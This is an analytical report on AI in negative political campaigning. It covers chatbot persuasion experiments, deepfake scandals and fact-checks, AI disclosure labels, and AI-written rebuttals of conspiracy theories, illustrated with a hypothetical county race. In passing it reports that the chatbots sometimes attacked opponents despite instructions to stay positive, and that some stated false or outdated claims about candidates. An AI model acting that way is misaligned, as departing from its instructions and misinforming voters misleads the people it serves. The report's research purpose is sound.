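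The chatbots were more persuasive about policy, where the gap between them was about 3.8 points, than about personal characteristics, where it was about 1.9. The difference is barely statistically significant, and its confidence interval includes zero if the researchers exclude 65 people who failed an attention check. The researchers randomized only the topic, so a conversation about integrity could consist entirely of praise for Harris or entirely of criticism of Trump. The result is therefore not a finding about attacks, although Nai and Vargiu once called the comparison "character vs. policy attack" in their review.

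### Canada, Poland and a ballot measure

In 2025, the researchers repeated the experiment before the Canadian federal election and the Polish presidential election. They dropped the discussions of personal characteristics and the instruction to discourage opponents from voting. The table gives the gap between the two opposing chatbots in each country when both used the standard instructions.

| Election | Participants | Gap in preference (0–100 scale) | Gap in intended votes (percentage points) |
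|---|---|---|---|
| United States, 2024 | 2,306 | 2.9 | Harris 3.1, Trump 2.2 |
| Canada, 2025 | 766 | 10.0 | Carney 8.4, Poilievre 9.8 |
| Poland, 2025 (first round) | 523 | 9.9 | Trzaskowski 9.5, Nawrocki 6.3 |

In Canada, the pro-Carney chatbot moved people 4.6 points toward Mark Carney, and the pro-Poilievre chatbot moved them 5.2 points toward Pierre Poilievre. In Poland, each chatbot moved people about 5.2 points toward its candidate. Neither side had a clear advantage. The choice of language model did not significantly change the average effect in either country.

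Lin and colleagues suggest several reasons for the smaller American effects. Voters had already heard a great deal about Trump, the race had only two main candidates, and the American chatbots had to win over opponents while also discouraging them from voting, two goals that conflict. If familiarity is the main reason, both praise and attacks from a chatbot could have a larger effect in a local race like the one between Whitlock and Reyes, where most voters know little about either candidate.

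The ballot measure was a Massachusetts proposal to license and legalize psychedelic substances. As a neutral comparison, some of the 501 participants talked to a chatbot that argued only that cats are better than dogs. Relative to that group, a chatbot arguing for a yes vote raised support among strong opponents by 14.8 points, and one arguing for a no vote lowered support among strong supporters by 5.6 points. Among people with less extreme views, the yes and no chatbots produced a 22.7-point gap in support, but there was no neutral group, so it is unclear which chatbot moved people more.

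Arguing against a proposal resembles an attack, and here it had the smaller effect. However, the two chatbots talked to different kinds of people, and those who strongly favored psychedelics may have been harder to persuade. The researchers deleted a sentence speculating about the difference in effects after that difference failed a stricter statistical test. A ballot measure also has no candidate whom voters can punish for attacking a rival, so the experiment can't measure the backlash an attack might cause in an election.

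### When the chatbots criticized the opponent

The chatbots sometimes criticized opponents, even though they were instructed to be positive. One told a Polish voter that Nawrocki was "embroiled in controversies related to housing issues" and that Trzaskowski stood for transparency, which is a contrast message. Another told an American worried about immigration that Harris's supposed support for open borders was a misconception, which is closer to a rebuttal. A single conversation could contain all three kinds of message.

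The researchers had two language models score each conversation for 27 strategies, including highlighting the favored candidate's strengths, highlighting the opponent's faults, and combining the two. They then looked for the strategies most closely associated with changes in preference. According to one reviewer's summary of the US results, politeness, facts and personalized replies were associated with more persuasion, while negativity and attempts to provoke anger were not.

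This correlation could be misleading because the chatbot chose when to criticize, based partly on the voter. In one conversation, the pro-Harris chatbot reminded a participant that they had said Trump lies almost every time he speaks. Someone who says that probably prefers Harris already and has little room to move toward her. If chatbots criticized opponents mostly with people like this, attacks would look weaker than they are.

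The scoring may also blur the distinction. Under the published rules, a conversation with strong criticism and some praise should get half marks for criticism, half marks for contrast and full marks for praise. The full marks for praise are probably a misprint, but if the researchers used the rule as printed, they credited promotion with the results of conversations that were mostly attacks.

Rebuttal is even harder to assess. The list includes answering objections before the voter raises them, which resembles prebunking. But Lin and colleagues left out answering objections the voter had raised, because how often the chatbot does this depends on how much the voter objects. Voters who object a lot are probably also harder to persuade, so rebuttals would tend to appear in the least successful conversations.

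The Polish experiment came closest to randomizing tone. The researchers gave some chatbots a prompt that still asked them to explain why one candidate was better but no longer told them to be positive, respectful or factual. These chatbots used much the same strategies as the others, apart from telling fewer stories, and were about as persuasive, so comparing the two groups provides little evidence about tone. The result suggests that the models available in 2025 did not attack much unless someone asked them to. A campaign can ask for attacks, and the experiment doesn't show how well those would work.

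### One scale for two candidates

The main measure also does not separate attack from promotion. In their review, Nai and Vargiu objected that a scale running from one candidate to the other forces voters to compare the two, even though they may have separate opinions of each. A score of 50 could mean that a voter likes both candidates equally or dislikes them equally.

For example, suppose a chatbot's attack lowers Reyes's rating by 5 points and Whitlock's by 2, while its promotion raises Whitlock's rating by 3 and leaves Reyes's unchanged. Both messages move the gap between the candidates 3 points in Whitlock's favor, and a scale running from Reyes to Whitlock might show the same change for each. The researchers would then not know that the attack had caused a backlash.

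The researchers replied that they had also asked people how they would vote, with options such as a third candidate or not voting, and found effects of similar size. This is a good answer to the concern that the scale exaggerated the effects, but it doesn't show whether voters came to like one candidate more or the other less.

The Canadian experiment did include separate ratings of the two parties. People felt 2.2 points warmer toward the Liberals after talking to the pro-Carney chatbot than after talking to the pro-Poilievre one, and 3.9 points cooler toward the Conservatives. But each figure again compares two chatbots, so the Liberals' 2.2 points could come from the pro-Carney chatbot's praise, the pro-Poilievre chatbot's criticism, or both.

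The setting also made backlash unlikely. The researchers told participants that the AI was neutral and revealed its persuasive purpose only afterward. Someone annoyed by a chatbot's criticism of Trump therefore had little reason to blame Harris for it. Voters might react differently to a chatbot openly run by her campaign.

### Facts as the source of persuasion

The researchers randomized the use of facts, but not tone. In Canada and Poland, they told some chatbots to persuade without facts, evidence or reasoned argument, so these chatbots relied on stories and metaphors. One compared Carney to a seasoned captain in turbulent waters and then to a skilled gardener. Without facts, the gap between the opposing chatbots fell from 10.0 points to 4.2 in Canada and from 9.9 to 2.2 in Poland.

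However, the instruction banned "counterevidence" and "critical thinking" as well as facts, and it left out the usual request to counter opposing arguments. One reviewer called the prompt "extremely lobotomizing". The chatbot may therefore have been less persuasive partly because it couldn't answer objections, which would make rebuttal more important than it seems if the result is attributed to facts alone.

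Another group of Polish chatbots provides some evidence against that explanation. The researchers let them use facts but told them not to respond to the voter's particular concerns, arguments or questions. The gap between the opposing chatbots fell by only 1.6 points, with a confidence interval from a fall of 6.0 to a rise of 2.9. General arguments for a candidate seem to have produced most of the gap, though the interval is too wide to rule out a substantial benefit from answering objections. The objections were also the voters' own doubts, which may be harder or easier to overcome than a rival's attack.

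Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, similarly found that on controversial political issues in the United States, neither tailoring messages to the person nor having the AI interact with them was clearly more persuasive than a generic message. If that holds for candidates, AI's ability to tailor attacks to each voter may be less of an advantage than campaigns hope.

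Larger experiments on political issues also suggest that facts make chatbots persuasive. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on two studies, Vargiu and Nai (2025) summarize research that Hackenburg and colleagues published in *Science* the same year. The research covered nearly 77,000 people, 19 language models and 707 issues. Models trained with ten times as much computing power were about 1.6 percentage points more persuasive. Additional training specifically for persuasion had a larger effect, making models up to 50 percent more persuasive. A version that combined every technique moved opinions by an estimated 16 points on average, and by 26 among people who initially disagreed.

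The most convincing models put the most information into their messages and also made the most errors. Either their true claims or their false ones could explain why they persuaded people, because a less accurate chatbot can still provide more true information if it makes more claims. For example, if one chatbot makes 10 claims, 90 percent of them accurate, and another makes 30, 70 percent of them accurate, the first gives the voter 9 true claims and 1 false one, and the second gives 21 true and 9 false.

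The election experiments suggest that false claims did not make the chatbots more persuasive. Lin and colleagues used another AI model to rate the accuracy of the chatbots' statements from 0 to 100. The pro-Trump chatbot scored 22.5 points lower than the pro-Harris one, yet it was no more persuasive. Chatbots for the right-leaning candidates in Canada and Poland were also less accurate, by smaller margins. The researchers found no association between accuracy and persuasion, but they did not randomize accuracy.

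The ratings are also an imperfect measure of truth. The AI fact-checker gave 0 out of 100 to a paragraph that praised Harris's transparency and criticized Trump's approach to governing, partly because it classified the paragraph as subjective and biased. One-sided opinions could therefore lower a chatbot's score even without false factual claims.

### Which side has more facts to use

If facts drive persuasion, the advantage should go to whichever approach, attack or promotion, has more useful facts. Suppose Whitlock's chatbot can find ten unpopular votes in Reyes's record but only five achievements in Whitlock's. If each fact improved Whitlock's margin by 0.4 points, the attacks would add 4 points and the promotion 2. If Reyes were a newcomer with no voting record, Whitlock would have little to attack and promotion would work better. This example is simplified, since a serious scandal can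 matter more than ten minor votes, but it suggests that chatbots may give attacks an advantage against politicians with long records, but not in general.

AI could make those records much easier to use. Few voters would read ten years of county board minutes, but a language model can search them for the votes most likely to trouble a particular person. It can search for the good that Reyes did just as easily, but a politician's campaign has usually publicized the achievements already, while damaging votes may have gone unnoticed. New information may have more effect than familiar information, so better searching could help attackers more. The chatbot experiments didn't test this, because they didn't separate new facts from familiar ones.

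A dishonest campaign can invent claims instead of searching a candidate's record. It can invent an award as easily as a bribe, so ease of fabrication alone doesn't favor attack. The chatbots' errors in the US experiment show that false or outdated praise is also easy to produce. One chatbot praised Harris for supporting Medicare for All, a policy she had dropped. The attacker has an advantage if someone exposes the lie, because false praise then tends to backfire, while a false accusation can leave a belief echo.

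That difference matters less if nobody finds out what the chatbot said. Reyes's campaign can see Whitlock's television ads and answer them, but it may never learn what a chatbot told a voter in private. A false attack that goes undetected doesn't have to withstand a rebuttal, and neither does undetected false praise of Whitlock. Private conversations therefore seem to favor attack over rebuttal much more than they favor attack over promotion.

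A chatbot rebutting an attack also has fewer facts to choose from. If the clinic vote fails to impress someone, Whitlock's chatbot can move to another subject, while Reyes has to explain that vote. If the new building has the same doctors, that fact may be enough to rebut the attack. But if the merger made some patients travel much farther, a chatbot that can produce 30 claims still may not have a good answer.

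### Chatbots compared with ads and people

Vargiu and Nai argue that AI persuasion operates on a different scale from political advertising. The results from Canada and Poland fit this claim better than those from the United States. The average ad in the 2016 experiments moved a candidate's rating by the equivalent of about 1.2 points on a 0–100 scale. Each American chatbot moved the average participant by a similar amount, 1.4 points, though the questions differed and the conversations took far longer than watching an ad. Lin and colleagues told the reviewers that their effects were not much larger than those of ads, particularly in the US election.

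Vargiu and Nai also draw the hopeful lesson that civility and facts still matter. Persuasion fell when the researchers removed facts, which is strong evidence that facts matter. The evidence for civility is much weaker, because the chatbots were polite whether or not they were told to be, and no group of participants talked to a rude one. An uncivil AI attack might provoke the same backlash as uncivil human attacks did in earlier research, but these experiments didn't test that.

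None of the election experiments included human persuaders, so they can't measure AI uplift either. The best evidence on uplift is a comparison Hackenburg and colleagues published in June 2026, in which AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Both groups were skilled, so weak human competition is unlikely to explain the result.

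The implications for attack are less clear. An appeal for donations usually resembles promotion more than attack, so the donation result might be better evidence of AI's ability to promote. AI's general advantage over people in persuasion does not establish whether it strengthens attacks or promotions more.

AI's advantage over people also matters little if voters won't talk to it. Participants in the election experiments had signed up for surveys, and in Canada the effects were larger among people who trusted AI more. Voters who opposed a candidate moved the most, but they are probably the least likely to open a chat with that candidate's campaign. The difficulty of getting voters to chat is also the main reason chatbots were not considered a substantial threat in the earlier study of campaign costs, even though they cost less per persuaded voter.

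At that study's estimate of $48 to $74 per voter, a campaign with $300,000 could persuade about 4,100 to 6,300 people with chatbots if enough people agreed to talk to them, compared with 3,000 by traditional methods. Backlash would raise the cost per vote of attacks. Suppose Whitlock's chatbot attacks an opponent and wins voters at $60 each, but drives away one voter for every three it wins. Whitlock then pays $180 for a net gain of two votes, or $90 per vote. A promotion that won voters at $60 each without driving any away would be a third cheaper. The attack would have to win voters at $40 each to match it.

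## Deepfake attacks, AI labels and penalties for using AI

The chatbots in the election experiments argued mostly about things that candidates had really said or done, but a deepfake can show voters misconduct that never happened. By June 2026, more than 30 US states had passed laws on AI-generated media in political ads, according to *AI Restrictions in Political Ads* (2026), and the most common kind requires an AI label. Many people disapprove of AI in campaigns, so a deepfake attack helps its sponsor only if, after any correction, it still hurts the opponent more than it hurts the sponsor.

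### What a fabricated scandal costs the target

In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger tested made-up scandals about Elizabeth Warren, who had sought the Democratic presidential nomination in 2020. They had a professional Warren impersonator perform embarrassing remarks modeled on politicians' past hot-mic gaffes, then turned the footage into deepfakes. In fall 2020, they showed 5,724 Americans an imitation Facebook feed of real stories about the primary candidates. Some feeds also contained a scandal, presented as a deepfake video, an audio clip, text, or a comedy skit that made clear an impersonator was performing. Others contained a real attack ad against Warren or no extra item.

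*Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, a summary from one author's university, Washington University in St. Louis, reports that the video and the text each deceived 42 percent of people and the audio deceived 44 percent. The video lowered people's opinion of Warren, but not significantly more than the ordinary attack ad did.

In an earlier version of the paper, the deepfake video lowered Warren's rating by an estimated 4.5 points on a 0–100 scale, compared with seeing no extra item, and the text lowered it by 1.6. The difference of 2.9 points had a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.2 to 6.1. These estimates don't support the firm conclusion that Nieman Lab, which covers journalism, drew when it reported on that version, that people who saw the deepfake thought no worse of Warren than people who read a headline.

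*Deepfakes as a Democratic Threat* (Dan, 2025) found a clearer gap between video and text in an experiment with 2,085 people. Fake videos suggesting a sex, corruption or prejudice scandal substantially harmed an innocent politician, worsening people's attitudes, emotions and voting intentions. Text-only fakes did not. In both this experiment and the Warren study, text did little and the estimated damage from video was larger. The two studies differ mainly on whether the gap could be due to chance.

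Dan also compared deepfakes with "cheapfakes", videos made with traditional editing, and found that both did substantial harm. This comparison comes close to measuring AI uplift for attacks, and it shows little sign of any. The extra damage seems to come from video in general. AI still matters if it lets a county campaign make a convincing video that once required a skilled editor, but that would lower the cost of the attack rather than make it more persuasive to each viewer.

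In an Irish experiment, *An average Joe, a laptop, and a dream*, Murphy, Ching and colleagues (2025) asked a first-year undergraduate to make political deepfakes quickly with tools available online. The 443 participants saw an invented scandal about either Simon Harris, the deputy prime minister, or Mary Lou McDonald, an opposition leader, between two true news stories. According to *Homemade political deepfakes can fool voters* (Hedrih, 2025), 6 percent of those who read about the scandal falsely remembered it, compared with 14 percent of those given an audio or video deepfake and 25 percent of those shown a better video made with a paid service.

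The effects on voting intentions were less consistent. Hedrih reports that the paid video reduced desire to vote for Harris by 23 percent and the audio clip by 31 percent, although the paper's abstract puts the largest reduction at 20 percent. The fakes about McDonald had no effect on voting intentions in any format. Participants rated how much they agreed that they would vote for the politician, so a fall of 23 percent doesn't mean that 23 in 100 voters switched. The groups were also small, since 443 people were divided among several formats and two targets. Murphy and colleagues conclude that deepfakes were not consistently more effective than text, and the difference between the Harris and McDonald results suggests that the target or story mattered at least as much as the format.

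### Clips that hurt even when viewers doubt them

Disbelief in a deepfake protects the candidate it targets less than one might expect. In *Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors*, Hameleers, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) describe experiments they ran in 2021 with more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. The American deepfake showed Nancy Pelosi, then the Democratic speaker of the House, sympathizing with the rioters who had broken into the Capitol. The Dutch one showed Sybrand Buma, a moderate Christian Democrat, giving an extreme anti-immigrant speech.

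*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports that people found the deepfakes of Pelosi and Buma far less believable than genuine speeches, but still thought less of both politicians after watching them. The drop was largest among the politicians' own supporters, because opponents' ratings were already too low to fall much further. The deepfakes may therefore have put few votes at risk.

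An Austrian experiment with 802 participants had a similar result. In *Beyond Credibility*, Weikmann, Egelhofer and Lecheler (2025) compared a genuine video of Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, with three misleading versions: one with a false caption, a cheapfake and a deepfake. Participants gave the cheapfake and the deepfake low marks for credibility but still came away with a false belief. Only the deepfake harmed their opinion of von der Leyen.

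That last result seems to contradict Dan's, but it may not be evidence of AI uplift. In the deepfake, von der Leyen appeared to state the false claim outright, whereas the cheapfake was used only to strengthen it. The deepfake may have done more harm because of what she seemed to say. Isolating the effect of AI would require using the same words in both versions.

This damage resembles the emotional belief echoes that Thorson described. Cailin O'Connor, a philosopher at the University of California, Irvine, makes a similar argument about synthetic ads in Axios' *Welcome to the AI election where your eyes lie to you* (2026). Some viewers may also be only fairly sure a clip is fake. Someone who gives the Pelosi video a one-in-five chance of being real would call it unbelievable but still have reason to trust her a little less.

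Either explanation counts against the view that outrageous fakes are harmless. In a second task, Barari and colleagues asked participants to pick out the deepfakes among eight news videos. Only 21 percent correctly identified a clip in which Hillary Clinton made an uncontroversial point about her opponent's tax plan, while 89 percent spotted one in which Donald Trump announced his resignation. Lucas argues that a fake loses credibility as it becomes more controversial, which limits its potential to cause a scandal. But the Pelosi and Buma clips did damage even though they were out of character enough to arouse suspicion.

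Most of that damage was gone by the end of the week. Among the Americans, seeing the video twice increased the damage but didn't make the clip more believable. A single deepfake in September would therefore probably lose Reyes few votes in November, but one released two days before the election could still be affecting opinion when people voted. In the experiment, nobody argued about the clip on television or shared it with friends. The damage from a real scandal could last longer because people do both, or fade faster because the target responds.

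### When a fact-check repairs the damage

Dan found that a journalistic fact-check substantially reduced the harm from the fake scandals and in some cases eliminated it. In the experiments by Hameleers and colleagues, a fact-check right after the video made people even less likely to believe it but did not restore the politician's reputation. Petrova writes both that the fact-checks failed to undo all the harm and that they completely failed to reverse it, so it is unclear whether they repaired any. Warning people beforehand, with tips on spotting fabricated news, had almost no effect.

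The best explanation for the difference is probably that the damage from Dan's videos depended more on belief. They alleged misconduct, and a viewer who learns that it never happened loses the main reason to think less of the politician. Most people who saw the Pelosi clip already doubted it, so a fact-check could do little to reduce belief in it. Suppose one deepfake shows Reyes taking a bribe and another shows Reyes screaming at clinic patients, and hardly anyone believes the second. This table assumes that a fact-check removes all the damage that comes from belief and none of the damage from the unpleasant impression.

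| Deepfake of Reyes | Points lost through belief | Points lost through the impression | Total loss | Loss after the fact-check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking a bribe | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Screaming at patients | 0.5 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.5 |

The bribe video does twice as much harm at first, but the less believable video has the larger effect after a fact-check. An attacker who expects a quick fact-check might therefore prefer the less believable video.

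The wording of the fact-checks could also have mattered. Those in the American and Dutch experiments refuted the statements in the videos point by point. Showing that an argument for the Capitol riot is wrong does little for Pelosi's reputation unless readers also understand that she never made it, whereas showing that a fake scandal is false clears the politician. The two studies used different clips and politicians, so comparing them can't show which explanation is right. An experiment could settle the question by testing two kinds of fact-check on the same plausible and implausible deepfakes, one refuting the claim and the other explaining that the video is fake.

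Telling people that a clip is fake seems to help them remember what is real. *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024) tested this with videos of Joe Biden and found that labels worked especially well for people who disliked him. Political ideology accounted for about 23 percent of the variation in how believable people found the fake statements. But these results concern people's judgments about the statements, not their opinions of Biden.

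Murphy and colleagues found more encouraging results. They told participants afterward that the scandals were fake, and in a follow-up study with 300 people a week later, they found no lasting change in beliefs or memories. But the Pelosi and Buma effects had also largely faded within a week, so some of the damage would have disappeared anyway, and telling participants the truth may have helped less than it seems.

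People also overlook or ignore signs that a clip is fake. In the earlier version of the Warren study, 30 percent of those who saw the comedy skit thought it was more likely real than not, even though it revealed the impersonator. Even an obvious parody can therefore fool some viewers, and a small notice may not correct the impression.

### Real clips that politicians call fake

Deepfakes can also help the side under attack. Once voters know that anyone can fabricate a video, a candidate can dismiss a genuine one. In *Watch out for false claims of deepfakes, and actual deepfakes*, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) found across several studies that politicians can gain support by falsely claiming that a real scandal is fake, which they call the "liar's dividend". The gain was not limited to one party's supporters. The excuse was less believable when the evidence was a video rather than a written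 report.

Voters are receptive to such denials when a scandal involves their own side. In the task with eight videos, 50 percent of Republicans but only 20 percent of Democrats believed a real recording in which Barack Obama hinted to the Russian president at a post-election deal. Democrats were also more likely to doubt a real clip that reflected well on Trump, in which he urged Americans to take precautions against COVID-19. Only 58 percent of them accepted it as real, compared with 81 percent of Republicans. In Ireland, a third of participants called a true story fake.

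The liar's dividend weakens true attacks, which reduces any advantage attackers have. It would help Reyes little in the clinic race because the vote is in the public record, but it would be more useful to a candidate whose misconduct is known only from a recording. As deepfakes improve, denials of video evidence may become more believable too. Deepfakes could therefore make true attacks less effective while making false ones easier.

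### Labels that hurt the sponsor

Scott Brennen and colleagues at New York University's Center on Technology Policy tested AI labels in 2024. They showed about 1,000 people ads for invented candidates in county commission races. Some ads had no label. Others had either Michigan's label, which calls the video "manipulated" and warns that it shows things nobody actually said or did, or Florida's, which says the video was made partly with generative AI.

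In Marketplace's *AI labels on digital political ads might backfire on candidates, research shows* (2024), Brennen explains that people who saw an unlabeled attack ad rated the attacker and the target about equally. Adding an AI label significantly lowered ratings of the attacker but did not change ratings of the target.

The effects were small, partly because many people missed the labels. Engadget's *Viewers don't trust candidates who use generative AI in political ads* reports that as many as 37 percent didn't recall seeing one. Suppose an attack lowers Reyes's support by 3 points and Whitlock's by 2, for a net effect of 1 in Whitlock's favor. If Whitlock loses another 2 points among people who notice a label, and 37 percent miss it, the average extra loss is 0.63 × 2 = 1.26 points. The net effect falls to −3.26 − (−3) = −0.26. If everyone noticed the label, it would fall to −1.

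Engadget reports that labels on promotional ads also made viewers find the promoted candidate less trustworthy and less appealing. If the penalty were equal for both kinds of ad, the attack advantage would be unchanged. Brennen called the result for attack ads the biggest surprise, which may mean the penalty is larger for attack ads, but a campaign would need to know the size of both penalties to be sure.

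A study by the American Association of Political Consultants (AAPC) Foundation tested a contrast ad, a mock mayoral ad in which a candidate praised himself and criticized his opponent. The researchers made two versions from the same script, one without AI and one that used AI for the candidate's voice and facial expressions. They showed each version with and without a label saying the ad "has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence", and viewers recorded their reactions as they watched.

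According to Campaigns & Elections' *AI Disclaimers on Campaign Ads Are Sowing Mistrust, Study Finds*, approval of the message fell sharply as soon as the label appeared, even on the ad made without AI. Larger type reduced trust, while many viewers overlooked smaller type. People less familiar with technology were more likely to report a loss of trust. The association has an interest in the result because it represents people who make political ads, and its director of advocacy used the findings to criticize current label laws. AAPC Foundation's *Disclosed But Not Understood* calls the study the first controlled one led by practitioners, but the study's main finding matches that of the New York University experiment, which academics ran.

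If the label lowers approval whether or not an ad contains AI, the penalty is for disclosure. A campaign that uses AI and hides it avoids that penalty unless someone finds out. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* reports that 20 percent of Republican consultants, 11 percent of Democratic ones and 6 percent of nonpartisan ones would consider it ethical to make an entire ad with AI and not tell the public. Label laws therefore mostly hurt the campaigns that obey them, and someone who fabricates a bribe to deceive voters has an obvious reason not to comply.

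Labels have less effect on arguments about policy. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), about 95 percent of people who saw an AI label believed it. Yet the label changed the persuasiveness of messages about public policies by only 0.11 points compared with no label, with a confidence interval from −1.73 to 1.96. The messages' overall effect was almost 10 points, according to Hedrih's *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing them* (2026), so even the largest loss in that interval would leave most of the effect.

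These messages had no candidate for readers to punish, and the label identified who wrote the text without implying that anything in it was fake. The result fits the New York University finding that a label did not change ratings of the target. If Whitlock's campaign admitted that AI wrote a factual attack on the clinic vote, readers might distrust Whitlock more and still think less of Reyes for the vote.

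### Disapproval that doesn't reach the party

Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns*, found no such penalty for political parties. In their first survey, of 1,199 Americans, about 68 percent said that using deepfakes for negative campaigning violated norms, and 69 percent said the same of using them for self-promotion. These similar levels of disapproval are a reason to doubt that disapproval of deepfakes alone would push campaigns away from attack.

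In a later experiment, the researchers told some participants about deceptive uses of AI by Democratic candidates and others about deceptive uses by Republican ones. The 4,451 participants were split almost evenly among Democrats, Republicans and independents. Partisans recognized their own party's conduct as a violation of norms, but no group significantly lowered its rating of the party responsible. Equivalence tests, which check whether any effect is too small to matter, ruled out a substantial change.

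Some of the disapproval went to AI itself. In another of their experiments, with 1,985 people, 29 percent of those who read nothing about AI in campaigns supported completely stopping AI development and use, compared with 38 percent of those who read about deceptive uses. That difference may matter to AI companies, but it does not deter a campaign, because tighter rules would affect its opponent politically as well.

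People seem to penalize organizations for using AI to contact them. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) asked 1,800 people each in the United States and Britain to imagine a campaign contacting them about a political issue they cared about. The scenarios randomly varied whether a human or a chatbot would contact them, and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade. In both countries, people considered contact by AI less acceptable and more threatening to their autonomy, and trusted the organization behind it less. They had similar objections to openly persuasive contact, whether it came from a human or a chatbot.

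These studies differ in what people learned and in what they rated.

| Study | What people learned | What they rated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York University, in Marketplace | An invented candidate's attack ad used AI | The candidate | Lower |
| AAPC Foundation, in Campaigns & Elections | A mock mayoral ad used AI | The message | Lower |
| Jungherr and colleagues | A party's candidates had deceived voters with AI | The party | No significant change |
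| Jungherr and Rauchfleisch | A chatbot would contact them | The contact and the organization | Lower |

The results for candidates and parties seem to conflict most on how party loyalty affects the penalty. In the New York University experiment, people lowered their ratings of candidates from their own party or with no party, but hardly changed their already low ratings of the other party's candidates. Jungherr and colleagues found no penalty for parties, even among independents. The likely reason is again familiarity, since most Americans have known the two parties for decades and participants knew almost nothing about the invented county candidates. A local politician like Whitlock should therefore expect a larger penalty than a national party.

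The results might also conflict because people learned about the AI in different ways. Participants in the party experiment read a description, while those in the label experiments watched the ad itself. An experiment could separate the two explanations by showing the same labeled ad from a well-known politician and from an unknown one. Without such a test, the null result for parties is weak evidence that an individual candidate could use a deepfake without a penalty.

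The outreach results are less relevant to attacks because respondents only imagined a conversation, and the researchers didn't vary whether the chatbot would praise or criticize anybody. In both countries, AI contact lowered five of the six ratings but not willingness to take part, so people may disapprove of a campaign's chatbot and still talk to it. Participants in the election experiments believed the chatbots were neutral, so the chatbots avoided some of this disapproval.

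All these penalties also depend on voters knowing who is responsible. The Pelosi, Buma and Irish experiments measured damage to the target and had no identified sponsor, so they can't show a net effect. The New York University experiment measured effects on both candidates, but its ads were labeled and openly came from one of them. A false clip from an anonymous account could spare Whitlock the backlash, much as an ad from an unfamiliar outside group can. Jungherr and colleagues note that AI lets ordinary supporters make near-professional content, so Whitlock's campaign might not even know who made the clip.

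## AI used to answer false or hostile claims

Whitlock's campaign can use a language model to write a false charge, and Reyes's can use the same model to answer it. No published experiment seems to have tested whether an AI-written rebuttal restores voters' opinion of the candidate who sends it. The nearest evidence is about campaign content in general. Higher Ground Labs' *AI and Political Ad Content*, a report by an investor in campaign technology, describes randomized trials in which AI-assisted content sometimes did as well as human-made content. Most research on defensive uses of AI is about conspiracy theories and election rumors, which are also accusations, though usually against a government or an institution.

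### Arguing people out of a conspiracy theory

The approach began with an experiment in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024). Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, then argued against the theory over three rounds of messages. It had each person's reasons from the start, so it could respond to them rather than to the theory in general. A comparison group chatted with the model about something else.

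In two experiments with 2,190 believers, the conversations lowered belief on a 0–100 scale by 16.8 points more than the unrelated chats in the first experiment and by 12.3 points more in the second. In the first, belief had not significantly recovered 10 days or two months later, whereas the fact-checks tested in 2020 lost half their effect within weeks. The conversations even reduced belief in fraud in the 2020 presidential election, by 10.6 points.

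*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested why this works by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. The standard version lowered belief by 10.9 points, but a version in which the AI was told to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument lowered it by only 3.8. Halving the length of the replies or presenting the exchange as a debate made no detectable difference, although the experiment could reliably detect only differences larger than about half the full effect. In a second experiment, a single message had about 79 percent of the effect of a whole conversation.

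That is good news for Reyes, because getting voters to read a message is easier than getting them to chat. But the message answered reasons that each participant had just typed in, and a campaign emailing thousands of voters doesn't know why each of them believes a charge. The researchers also suggest that people might do about as well as the AI if they could supply comparable evidence. If so, AI helps with rebuttals mainly by finding the right facts quickly. A 2025 follow-up described by Carnegie Mellon University fits this view, since the conversations worked whether the researchers described the chatbot as an AI or as a human.

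New accusations are harder to answer because fewer facts are available. Costello, Rabb and colleagues ran experiments within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk (*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, 2026). Conversations with an AI lowered belief in conspiracy theories about each event by about 7 points more than an unrelated chat, and by about 6 points more than a list of the known facts. Almost nothing was public about the man who shot at Trump, so the AI relied less on evidence and more on urging caution and asking questions.

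In the Trump experiment, people believed the conspiracy theories less but did not trust the official explanation more, perhaps because no clear explanation existed yet. Similarly, voters might stop believing a charge against Reyes without accepting Reyes's account of what happened.

### Warning voters before a rumor arrives

In *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) ran an experiment in the two weeks before the 2024 US presidential election. They randomly assigned 5,432 registered voters to AI-written material that answered rumors about election fraud or covered neutral topics, such as planning how to vote. The rumors were about either non-citizens voting or dead and impossibly old people on the voter rolls. Everyone then read two real articles that made the false claims.

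About nine in ten participants got the material from a chatbot, and the rest read it as an article. The chatbot followed a script. One part interpreted the voter's message, another tracked which rumor to discuss next, and a third wrote the reply using the same information as the article. The researchers questioned 4,385 of the participants again the week after the election. The table shows the effects of prebunking on 0–10 scales.

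| Outcome | Before the election | After the election |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in the rumors the material answered | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Belief in rumors on the other topic | −0.48 | −0.44 |
| Confidence in the national election | +0.16 | +0.08 (not significant) |

The effect on belief in the targeted rumors was small, about 3 points out of 100, but it outweighed the effect of the misinformation. After reading the articles, people without prebunking moved 0.19 points toward the rumors, while people with it moved 0.13 points away. About 60 percent of the effect remained after the election.

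The gain in election confidence may have lasted longer than the table suggests. Republicans became about one point more confident in the election once Trump had won. This shift was several times larger than the effect of prebunking, so any remaining effect was hard to detect.

The effect on the other topic is encouraging because a campaign often can't predict which accusation it will face. However, both topics concerned how officials run elections, and the chatbot had general facts about election security that could help with either. A message about the clinics would be less likely to protect Reyes from an accusation of bribery. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) likewise found that AI conversations did not build a lasting ability to judge claims.

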